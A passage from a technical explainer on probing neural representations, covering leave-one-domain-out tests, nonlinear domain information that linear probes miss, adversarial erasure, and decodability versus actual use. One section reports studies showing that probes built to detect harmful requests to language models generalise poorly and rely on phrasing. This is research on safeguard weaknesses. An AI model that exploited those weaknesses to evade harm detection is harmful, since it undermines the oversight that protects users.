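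### Leaving one domain out

To test for overfitting to domains, an analyst with data from K hospitals can fit K label probes, each to all the hospitals but one, and score each probe on the hospital it missed:

$$s_k=\mathrm{Score}\big(g_{-k},D_k\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here D_k is the data from hospital k and g₋ₖ is the probe fitted to the other hospitals' data. The analyst should report all K scores, because an average of 0.80 could mean 0.80 at every hospital, or 0.95 at most of them and 0.50 at the rest. The analyst must also choose the penalty and layer without using data from hospital k, for example by leaving out each of the remaining hospitals in turn and keeping the settings that work best on average.

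If the encoder was trained on all K hospitals, this procedure tests only the probe, since the encoder may have learned to handle hospital k during training. Testing the whole model requires either training K encoders as well, each without one hospital, or finding a hospital that neither the encoder nor the probe has seen.

### Probes for malicious inputs

Some developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests to language models, and here the domain is the dataset that a request comes from. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted support-vector machines as probes to the last token's vector in the last layer of several models. One probe, on Google's Gemma-3-4b, learned to separate harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset from harmful questions in BeaverTailsEval. It correctly classified 99.6% of held-out examples from those two datasets, but only 29.5%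 of the requests in HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests.

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the probe's 29.5% accuracy is the share of them it caught. A coin toss would catch half, but it would also flag half of all harmless requests. The probe correctly classified 84.6% of Dolly, another set of harmless instructions. Averaging the two accuracies gives a balanced accuracy of 57%, which is poor but slightly above chance. A version fitted to a different set of harmful questions caught 7.5% of HarmBench and had a balanced accuracy of 49%.

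Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. On held-out examples from the sources used in training, the naive Bayes classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. High scores on those sources therefore require no understanding of harm. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only on those sources, so it does not show whether word counts would have failed as badly on HarmBench as the probes did.

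In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful parts of the questions while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Gemma probe fitted to Alpaca and HarmBench classified 98.6% of the original requests correctly but only 24.5% of the altered ones, so it still flagged about three-quarters of these harmless questions. When the altered questions were rephrased, it classified 90.5% correctly. This is strong evidence that the probe relied on phrasing. Its fitting data did little to prevent this, because the harmful requests differed from the harmless ones in phrasing as well as in content.

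The evidence about the code is much weaker. Wang and colleagues also plotted the codes in two dimensions, saw the harmful and altered questions cluster together, and concluded that the representation mainly reflects structure. But the plot shows only the directions in which the codes vary most, and harmfulness could lie along a direction with less variation. When prompted directly, Gemma classified 98.5% of the HarmBench requests as harmful, so the model can identify harmful requests, though perhaps only when the prompt calls for it. To test whether the code separates harmful questions from their altered versions without such a prompt, one could fit a new probe with altered questions among the harmless examples and test it on other pairs.

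### Probes that transfer better

Fitting a probe to more sources helps, but more on some datasets than on others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets and tested probes on each dataset after fitting them to the other 16. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probe, fitted to Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, had caught 41.7% and 29.0%. The classifiers differed slightly, but the AdvBench result suggests that the code contains a distinction that carries over to new sources but that Wang and colleagues' narrower fitting data had not revealed.

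Ordinary cross-validation still overstated the probes' performance. For Llama, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 over the left-out datasets. For three other models, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a separate probe identified the dataset 89.1% of the time. Dataset recognition cannot explain all of the fall, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless examples. Some of the fall in AUC may also come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes, whose scales may differ. Fomin tried seven standard ways of reducing dependence on the dataset, and none closed the gap.

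David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, instead changed the input by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message. They read the code at the end of that instruction. They measured AUC by ranking the harmful requests of each left-out dataset against a common pool of harmless ones. For HarmBench on Llama, the AUC was 0.81 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. Even without the instruction, a probe that had never seen HarmBench usually ranked its requests above harmless ones, so much of the low detection rate at a fixed threshold may come from a badly placed boundary.

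Averaged over nine datasets, the instruction raised the AUC by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen model whose AUC was already near the maximum. Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", with no mention of harm, raised the AUC almost as much, by 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. The instruction also changes the code, so an analyst who wants to know what the model represents in ordinary use should report the score obtained without it.

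## Why a low domain score does not show that the domain is gone

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in a code. If the domain affects the code in a way that no weighted sum picks up, the probe scores at chance even though the code still contains domain information. This happened with the earlier code of two signs, and it can also happen with a code that is a single number.

### One number that a linear probe cannot use

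Take again a number u that averages zero at both hospitals and has a standard deviation of 1 at hospital A and 3 at hospital B, and suppose that it follows a bell curve at each. Each hospital supplies half the scans. Values near zero then come mostly from A, and values far from zero in either direction come mostly from B. The two curves cross where

$$e^{-u^2/2}=\tfrac13\,e^{-u^2/18},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |u|=\sqrt{\tfrac94\ln 3}\approx 1.57.$$

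A rule that assigns a scan to B whenever |u| is above 1.57 correctly classifies 88% of the scans from A and 60% of those from B, or 74% overall.

Logistic regression on u stays at 50%, even with unlimited data. Its log loss ℓ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weighted sum, so the average loss at each hospital is at least the loss at the average sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(wu+b,\,d)\mid d]\;\ge\;\ell(w\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid d]+b,\,d)=\ell(b,d).$$

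The average of u is zero at both hospitals, so no weight does better than w = 0, and the probe gives every scan a probability of one half. The AUC is 0.5.

The same argument applies to a code of any length whose average is the same in every domain. LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, changes codes to meet this condition. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy. A linear classifier that assigns every scan with u above 1.57 to B is right 62% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this cutoff because it minimises log loss.

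If the analyst gives the probe u² as well as u, logistic regression can represent the true log-odds of hospital B exactly, since they are (4/9)u² − ln 3. The probe so reaches 74% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80.

### An adversary at chance and a fresh classifier above it

A more flexible classifier can also miss the domain, especially if it took part in training the encoder. Many methods for removing a domain use adversarial training, in which a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the domain from the code while the encoder learns to make it fail. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder in this way to predict the sentiment of tweets without revealing the author's race. With h for the encoder, c for the head and L for the log loss, the two goals are

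$$\min_{adv}\;L(adv(h(x)),d),\qquad \min_{h,c}\;L(c(h(x)),y)-\lambda\,L(adv(h(x)),d).$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the adversary. The encoder was a recurrent network, which processes a tweet word by word. The adversary was a small neural network with one hidden layer, so the experiment did not test linear probes.

The race labels came from a collection of tweets whose creators had estimated each author's race from location and wording, so the wording is unusually informative about the labels. A network trained directly to predict race from the tweets was right 83.9% of the time. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same design as the adversary and on the same data. The attacker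 reached 56.0% on the original test of 10,000 tweets, where sampling error is only about one point, and 59.7% on 166,000 further tweets that the encoder had never seen.

The pattern was the same for the other attributes and for a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. The adversary always ended within about four points of 50%.

| Encoder's task | Author's attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
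|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment task. It removed very little of the advantage for gender and age, where recognising individual authors may again have helped the attacker.

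The adversary's accuracy is a poor measure of how much domain information the code contains, because the encoder was trained to make that particular network fail while the network was still changing. Suppose one number in a code is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, and the adversary has learned to predict A when the number is positive. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong until it relearns the rule, and then the encoder can swap them again. The adversary's accuracy can average 50% over training even though a classifier fitted to the code at any moment would be right every time. Real encoders change more gradually, but a classifier fitted afterwards still has an advantage over the adversary because the code stays fixed while it learns.

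Overfitting is another possible explanation. Adversarial training might have worked on the training tweets but not on new ones. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg fitted attackers to 90% of the encoder's own training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. The attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so adversarial training had not fully worked on the training tweets either. Rare words may be part of the problem. Almost every attacker correctly predicted the author's race for some tweets, and these contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers disagreed. An encoder gets few chances to adjust how it handles a rare word.

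Stronger adversaries helped only a little. In the sentiment task, none of five larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, lowered the attacker's score for race. Tripling λ raised that score to 60.2%, and at five times the usual λ the encoder no longer learned sentiment. Using five adversaries at once lowered the score to 54.8%, the best result for this task, but with ten the encoder could not learn sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that a separately trained attacker is needed to check it.

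Researchers still report the adversary's score. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026) trains a network on particle-detector data so that its codes do not distinguish real measurements from simulated ones. Its adversary had an accuracy of 51% to 54% and a log loss of about 0.69, which is what guessing gives. Like the 49.0% for tweets, this is the adversary's score, and a fresh classifier might be better at telling the two domains apart.

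*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) fit a classifier after adversarial training and recovered attributes that the training should have suppressed. It gives two likely reasons: the adversary had too little capacity, and the attributes were correlated with the prediction target. A better adversary would help only with the first problem, because a code that keeps the label also keeps any domain information that can be inferred from the label.

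### Eight scores and three classifiers on the same skin-lesion codes

The choice of method can also reverse the conclusion about a code after training is finished. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, skin-lesion encoders learned diagnoses from one collection, ISIC, while training against an adversary that tried to tell ISIC from a second collection, PAD-UFES. The study fitted three probes to the lesion codes and also applied eight scores of the kind developers use to flag images unlike the training data.

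Five of the scores measure distance in the code. One uses the distance to the nearest diagnosis's average code, adjusted for how much the codes vary in each direction. Another uses the angle to that average, and three use the distance to the 1st, 10th or 50th nearest training image. Of the other three scores, one uses the head's outputs, one combines the outputs with the code, and one estimates how dense the training codes are nearby.

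| Method | Fitted to collection labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| five distance scores | no | 0.40–0.42 |
| three other scores | no | 0.39–0.45 |
| logistic regression and linear support-vector machine | yes | 0.72–0.75 |
| random forest | yes | 0.80–0.82 |

The scores and the probes give different results partly because the scores have a fixed direction. A greater distance from the training images always counts as a sign that an image is foreign, but the PAD-UFES images were closer than the ISIC test images. In the models without a separation penalty, their median squared distance to the nearest diagnosis was 8.6, compared with 13.5 for the ISIC test images. The ranking was therefore backwards, with an AUC of 0.40. Reversing it gives 0.60, so the distances did contain some information about the collection. But a developer would need labelled images from both collections to know that the ranking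 should be reversed, and a probe learns the direction from such labels.

Even 0.60 is well below the probes' scores. A distance reduces 16 numbers to one and discards the direction in which an image differs. Logistic regression can therefore separate two collections that the distance cannot, such as when their images lie equally far from a centre but on opposite sides. The reverse is true of the number u, where the distance from zero separates the hospitals and logistic regression fails.

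The study concludes that the domain information was decodable but largely inaccessible to seven of the eight scores. The exception was the score based only on the head's outputs, whose AUC rose with the separation penalty, but only to 0.51. The conclusion is fair, although PAD-UFES was the collection the encoders had trained against, so the distance scores might work better on a third collection. The probes' exact values are less certain, because the cross-validation may have put images of the same patient in different folds.

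### What a negative result needs

Before reporting that a code no longer contains information about the hospital, an analyst should try several kinds of classifier, because each can miss what another finds. A quick first step is to add the squares and products of the code's numbers to logistic regression, which would let it detect both the two-sign code and the difference in spread. A code of 64 numbers has 2,080 squares and products, but a code of 512 has more than 131,000, so a neural network or a kernel method is more practical for long codes. A kernel method compares each new code with the examples used for fitting and can draw curved boundaries.

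Testing with a neural network alone is not enough to show that the domain is gone. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that their networks were at chance on codes from which a kernel support-vector machine predicted the unwanted attribute with about 80% accuracy. When they compressed the codes to fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support-vector machine. The longer codes had contained the information, but the networks had failed to learn it from them.

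Akbari and colleagues therefore ran ten probes on every code (three networks with different random seeds and seven support-vector machines with different settings) and reported the highest accuracy. Taking the best of ten slightly overstates the accuracy, but this is safer than understating it when claiming that information has been removed. After the best of the earlier erasure methods had been applied, this test still predicted race or gender with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance. Some of the data were tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race.

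A stronger probe can also change which of two codes looks better. On small photographs in ten categories, a linear probe scored 50.3% on the code of Sumba and colleagues and 49.6% on the code of an older method. A nonlinear probe scored 66.6% on the first code and 69.1% on the second. These probes predicted labels, but a ranking of methods by how little domain information they leave could reverse in the same way.

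A statistical test of independence avoids the choice of a classifier. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, starts from a matrix K of similarities between every pair of codes and a matrix M of similarities between their domains. For n examples, its estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHMH),$$

where H subtracts the averages. With a suitable measure of similarity, the value for the whole population is zero only if the code and the domain are independent. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC both as a training penalty and in a permutation test afterwards. The test can still miss a dependence in a finite sample, particularly if the similarity measure is too coarse or too fine.

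Simai and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder removes an attribute completely, and nothing else, if its code is independent of the attribute and its decoder can rebuild the input exactly from the code and the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. They acknowledge that training only approximates these conditions, so the finished code still needs testing. On short biographies, their classifier predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which they describe as approximately chance. Akbari and colleagues put the share of men in that dataset at 53.7%. If the test set has the same share, the code may still contain a trace of gender.

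Flexible classifiers need more examples than a linear probe to find a pattern. The analyst can fit each classifier to a quarter of the fitting examples, then to half, then to all of them. If the domain score still rises from half to all, more data might raise it further. The held-out set has to be large enough for the confidence interval to exclude any domain score high enough to matter.

A positive control shows whether the procedure can find information known to be in the code. For example, the analyst can take a number in the code that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, triple it in a random half of the scans, and train the classifiers to predict which scans were altered. The best possible accuracy from that number is 74%, as in the earlier example. A classifier that stays at 50% cannot support a claim that the hospitals do not differ in this way, and logistic regression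 on the plain code will always stay at 50%. The control should use the same code length and number of examples as the real test. A real property known to be in the code, such as the diagnosis, is also worth testing, but finding an easy property does not show that the classifiers could find a faint one.

The conclusion should name the classifiers, as in "Logistic regression, a random forest and a kernel support-vector machine, fitted to 8,000 scans, did not predict the hospital with an AUC above 0.53." Others can check this claim and try to overturn it. No such test can show that the code is free of hospital information, because another classifier may predict the domain when these could not, as the random forest did on the Adult data.

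### When a linear test is enough

A linear probe is a reasonable test when only a linear head will ever use the code, because training the probe searches over all the weighted sums that such a head could compute. This reason no longer holds if someone later adds a hidden layer, retrains the encoder or gives the codes to other people.

Even with a linear head, the probe can miss a difference that affects decisions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* warns that a downstream model may still infer a property from other information left in the code. A simpler problem arises with the number u. If the head diagnoses pneumonia whenever u is above 1.57, it will diagnose it in 30% of patients at hospital B and 6% at hospital A, although logistic regression cannot tell the hospitals apart. The analyst should therefore also compare the full distribution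 of the head's weighted sum at each hospital, including its spread.

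## Why a high score does not show that the model uses the information

A probe does not use the diagnosis head, so a perfect score for predicting the hospital would be the same whether the head based every diagnosis on the hospital or did not use that information at all.

### A domain label that the head ignores

Sevetlidis constructs the extreme case by appending the domain to a trained model's code without letting the head use it. A probe can then decode the domain perfectly, but no prediction changes.

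Sevetlidis did this on PACS and OfficeHome, two collections of object images with four domains each. The PACS domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Sevetlidis trained a ResNet-18 network to classify the objects without domain labels, then froze it and appended four numbers to its 512-number code, with a 1 for the image's own domain and a 0 for each of the others. The table gives averages over three training runs.

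| Collection | Object accuracy, before and after | Domain accuracy, original code | Domain accuracy, domain appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.922 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| OfficeHome | 0.756 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores were certain in advance, as Sevetlidis acknowledges. In the same test on a network that detects smiles, the controls were to append either a random number or an attribute's shuffled values to the code. Each changed the average AUC for other facial attributes by less than 0.0001, so the extra length of the code was not the cause.

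Ordinary linear heads can ignore information in the code, even though nobody would add a hospital label to a diagnostic model's code and then tell the head to ignore it. A head for K classes computes K weighted sums, and its probabilities depend only on the K − 1 differences between them. PACS has seven classes, so a code of 512 numbers can move in at least 506 independent directions without changing the prediction. For a head that computes one weighted sum for pneumonia, the number is 511. Sevetlidis also notes that some kinds of model rule this out. If the head gave a different output for every different code, every change in the code would affect the output.

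The ignored information can also be spread across numbers that the model uses. Let s measure signs of disease, let t be +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, and let the code be (s + t, s − t). Both numbers change with the hospital, but a head that adds them gets 2s, which does not depend on the hospital. A probe that subtracts the second from the first gets 2t, which identifies the hospital perfectly. For a patient with s = 0.3, the code is (1.3, −0.7) at A and (−0.7, 1.3) at B, and the head's sum is 0.6 at both.

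In a large model, the probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the internal vectors of the language model Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with a probe for truth were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

### Background scores and errors in bird photographs

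Sevetlidis also compared models as they came out of training, without any such construction. The data were Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs. The label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird), and the domain is the background (water or land). In the usual training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a model can do well by using the background. Its errors then fall mainly on the mismatched birds. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background.

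Sevetlidis trained ResNet-18 networks in several ways, ten runs each, and selected versions whose validation accuracy and loss were close to those of ordinary training. Two methods limit how much the code can hold, one by making it narrow and the other by adding noise and a penalty. Another penalises codes that change when the image is slightly altered, and a contrastive method pulls codes of the same class together.

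| Training | Accuracy | Background score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| narrow code | 88.3% | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| noisy code | 88.8% | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| stable under alterations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |
| contrastive | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.0% |

The narrow and noisy codes had the lowest background scores but also the lowest worst-group accuracy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a lower score meant less reliance on the background. Worst-group accuracy varies a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 12 points, so these data do not establish that restricting the code does harm. The background scores are also all high and cover a small range. Still, the comparison does not support ranking these models' reliance on the background by their probe scores.

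### Tense in models that had no reason to learn it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task, then checked whether a probe could still detect it. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was therefore the same in every example and could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained matching models on an equally large random sample of the ordinary pairs.

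Afterwards they froze the encoders and probed the sentence codes for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. Their probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, so these are not linear scores. They kept the verbs that reveal tense separate between fitting and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table shows one of their four encoder designs, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal vectors. Guessing gives 50%.

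| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.79% | 82.93% | 63.07% | 63.75% |
| number of the subject | 78.81% | 79.53% | 69.12% | 68.50% |
| number of the object | 75.48% | 76.11% | 63.77% | 63.89% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. With pretrained vectors, the largest gap for any of the four designs was 2.6 points. The models trained only on past-tense pairs also did slightly better than the others at inference on past-tense pairs, so training without variation in tense did not hurt their performance on those pairs.

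The models in the first two columns started with word vectors pretrained on a large amount of text. Those in the last two started with random word vectors and had to learn them from the inference task. The pretrained vectors account for about 60% of the score above chance for tense but only about a third for the number of the subject, so pretraining explains much of the score but not all of it. Ravichander and colleagues did not include an untrained encoder, which would have shown how much of the remaining 63% to 69% needed no learning.

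A parser assigned the tenses automatically, and its method agreed with the probing benchmark's own labels for 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably stayed in the "constant" data. A few exceptions would do little to make a model learn tense, though. More importantly, the experiment controlled whether tense was useful in training but did not test whether the finished model used it. A head trained only on past-tense sentences has not been trained to handle the present tense, so its answers might change if someone altered the tense in the code. The result therefore shows that a high probe score does not imply that the task required the property. Testing whether a given model uses the property requires intervening on its code.

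To avoid the complications of real language, Ravichander and colleagues ran a second experiment on pairs of strings made of the letters a and b. The second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so it was unrelated to the answer. The model solved the task perfectly, and a probe could tell from its code whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy. When c appeared exactly in the pairs where the answer was yes, the probe reached 100%, less than ten points higher than when c was noise. Adversarial training did not remove this information in the noise condition. At each of six training strengths, a fresh classifier still detected the c at least 94.5% of the time.

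### Why unused information stays in a code

The domain is usually visible in the input, and it stays in the latent code unless the network removes it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much information probes could recover before training. They made images in which the shape, texture and colour of an object varied independently, and fitted logistic regressions to the upper layers of image networks. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, identified the colour perfectly. On images of large letters built out of small ones, accuracy was above 60% for both the large and the small letter, compared with 4.3% by chance.

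Hermann and Lampinen found that training on one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, but the others stayed above chance. The usual training objective rewards only correct predictions, so once the head gives an irrelevant feature no weight, removing it from the code brings no further reward. Still, the others became harder to decode, which shows that training does discard some unused information, so a high domain score after long training is not inevitable.

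Pretraining adds information that the final task does not need. Sevetlidis's smile detector started from weights trained on ImageNet, and its training did not use the other facial attributes. A linear probe on its code detected hats with an AUC of 0.975 and eyeglasses with 0.973. Hats have little to do with smiling, but the network probably learned to represent them during pretraining, when it learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

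Long codes have room for such leftovers. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the code in their letter experiment from 10 numbers to 600. Accuracy on the task stayed the same throughout, but the probe found the irrelevant c less often in the smaller codes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect decodability from length alone. Let r(x) be a suitable set of random features of the input, and let s(x) be a property that depends smoothly enough on the input. For any error ε above zero, if r(x) has enough numbers, there is almost certainly a linear probe w with

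$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot r(x)-s(x))^2\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

No part of r(x) is learned, so in the limit a linear probe can succeed on an encoder that has learned nothing about the property. The theorem does not establish whether a few hundred numbers are enough, because that depends on the data.

The remaining explanation is that the information correlates with useful features. For example, a code that measures severity partly identifies the hospital with the sicker patients. But correlation affects what a network learns less than one might expect. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise one feature while a second feature matched it in 10% (no correlation) to 90% of images. Training mostly left the second feature as decodable as it was in the untrained network or made it less so, and made it slightly more decodable only at 90%. When two features predicted the label equally well,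 the network favoured the one that was easier to decode before training, and the other sometimes became harder to decode after training.

Unused information may also take up very little of the code. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe and predicts the code from known properties of the input. In the top layers of a speech-recognition model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker better than its baseline, but knowing the speaker helped very little in reconstructing the code. The head could still use the speaker information, because it can give a small signal a large weight.

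### The same limit on the label score

Likewise, a high label score does not show that the model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs. Even if a probe can predict pneumonia from the code on balanced data, the head may still rely on information about the hospital.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 that had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds. They kept the encoder and replaced the head with one fitted by logistic regression on data with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the common cases. The code already contained enough information about the birds, but the original head had given the background too much weight.

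Their most extreme case used images made of two halves. The bottom half determined the label (a coat or a dress, for example), and the top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 that matched the label in every training image. The model was wrong on every test image where the halves disagreed. Logistic regression on the same model's code, fitted to balanced images, still identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed clothing or another digit. It did much less well when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, so a code does not always keep the harder feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extended the comparison to more datasets. Codes from ordinary training were highly competitive with codes from methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. The choice of architecture and pretraining also had a large effect on the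 codes.

More recent models show similar gaps. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B simple diagrams of circles and squares joined by arrows. Linear probes could decode an arrow's direction from the model's internal vectors, but when asked which way the arrow pointed, the model was right only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The study counts any probe accuracy above chance as a success and takes the best of many positions in the input, so a small excess over chance could be partly luck. Yoshida and colleagues also corrupted the vectors that their probes read best, and the model's answers got worse for some properties of the diagrams, so the model was using some of the information the probes had found.

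Whether a model uses the information can also depend on the layer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three models on twelve benchmarks in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They could read visual evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers.

### What a high score is still evidence for

The appended domain is a single counterexample, which is enough to prove that a high score does not imply use, but these results do not show that information usually goes unused. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) likewise states that there exist a code, a classifier and a probe such that the probe decodes a property that has no effect on the classifier. How often this happens in real models is an empirical question, and some evidence supports treating a high score as a sign of use. Belinkov cites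 2021 work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, as measured by description length, the more a model's predictions tended to be consistent with it.

A high score is probably stronger evidence of use when the property is hard to compute. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that needed several layers. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the hard one reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was relying on it. Easy features can be decoded with little or no training of the network, whereas a network has to learn to compute hard ones and seldom does so unless it uses them. The hospital is likely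 to be an easy feature if it affects the brightness or sharpness of an X-ray. Probing an untrained encoder is a rough way to check whether the feature is easy. For a pretrained model, the analyst should also probe the encoder from before it was trained to diagnose, since it may have learned the feature in pretraining for some other purpose.

A probe can show what a later user of the code could extract, even if the original head does not use it, and Belinkov and Ravichander and colleagues both recommend probes for this purpose. If a hospital gives its codes to other researchers, anyone who has them can fit the same probe and learn what it learned. A later user may also fit a new head, as Kirichenko and colleagues did to make better use of the information about the birds. But a new head can also start to use the hospital. For example, the original head for the code (s + t, s − t) adds the two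 numbers and so ignores the hospital. If s is a noisy measure of disease and someone uses logistic regression to fit a new head to data in which hospital A has more pneumonia, the new head will give the first number more weight than the second, and its diagnoses will depend on the hospital.

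## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

To test whether a model uses the hospital information in its code, an analyst has to find out how changing that information affects the output. A short calculation is enough for a linear head. For other heads, the analyst has to alter the code or the input and run the model again.

### An exact calculation for linear heads

Let w·z be the head's score, leaving out the offset, and let u be a direction of length one that carries the hospital. Removing u from the code gives z′ = z − (u·z)u, and the score becomes

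$$w\cdot z'=w\cdot z-(w\cdot u)(u\cdot z).$$

Here u·z is the patient's position along the hospital direction, and w·u is the head's weight on that direction. If w·u is zero, removing that direction changes no patient's score, however accurately a probe can predict the hospital from u·z.

In the earlier example, the code is (s + t, s − t), where s measures signs of disease and t is +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. The hospital direction is u = (1, −1)/√2. A head that adds the two numbers has w = (1, 1), so w·u = 0 and removing u from the code doesn't change the score. A head with w = (1, 0.5) has w·u ≈ 0.35. For a patient with s = 0.3, its score is 0.95 at A (a 72% probability of pneumonia) and −0.05 at B (49%). After u is removed, the score is 0.45 at both hospitals (61%).

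A small w·u can still matter if the hospitals are far apart along u, so the analyst should report the change in scores or diagnoses rather than the angle between w and u. If u·z does not average zero, setting it to zero also shifts every patient's score by the same amount. Setting it to its average avoids this shift. For a head with several classes, the calculation applies to the difference between two classes' weights.

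### Probe weights and the direction to test

The probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the hospital moves the code, so the probe's weights may not be a good choice for u. They worked in the example because the two directions were the same. Suppose instead that the code is (s + t, s). Changing the hospital changes only the first number, so it moves the code along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels s and leaves t, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2.

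Removing the probe's direction turns the code into (s + t/2, s + t/2), which gives the wrong answer for two heads. A head that adds both numbers has a score of 2s + t before and after the removal, so it appears not to use the hospital although its score depends on t. A head that takes only the second number has a score of s before the removal and s + t/2 afterwards, so the removal makes a head that ignored the hospital depend on it.

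The analyst can run this test on a linear head without a probe. Let δ be the average code at hospital A minus the average code at hospital B, computed among patients with the same diagnosis. If w is the head's weight vector, w·δ is the difference between the head's average scores at the two hospitals. The analyst should compute it separately for each diagnosis, because differences with opposite signs can cancel when diagnoses are pooled. If one hospital's patients are more severely ill, δ also includes severity, so the patients compared should be as similar as possible in other respects.

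Probe weights are even less reliable as a guide to individual numbers in a code. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses a sparse probe, one with few nonzero weights, to find the neurons responsible for a language model's false answers. Across three question sets, the probes selected 22 of the 348,160 candidate neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Nineteen of the 22 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues changed the penalty on the weights, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed among the highest-ranked.

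Switching off nine selected neurons reduced the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues describe the drop as a significant effect beyond random baselines, but their significance test compared the altered model with the unaltered one.

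### Erasure by repeated projection

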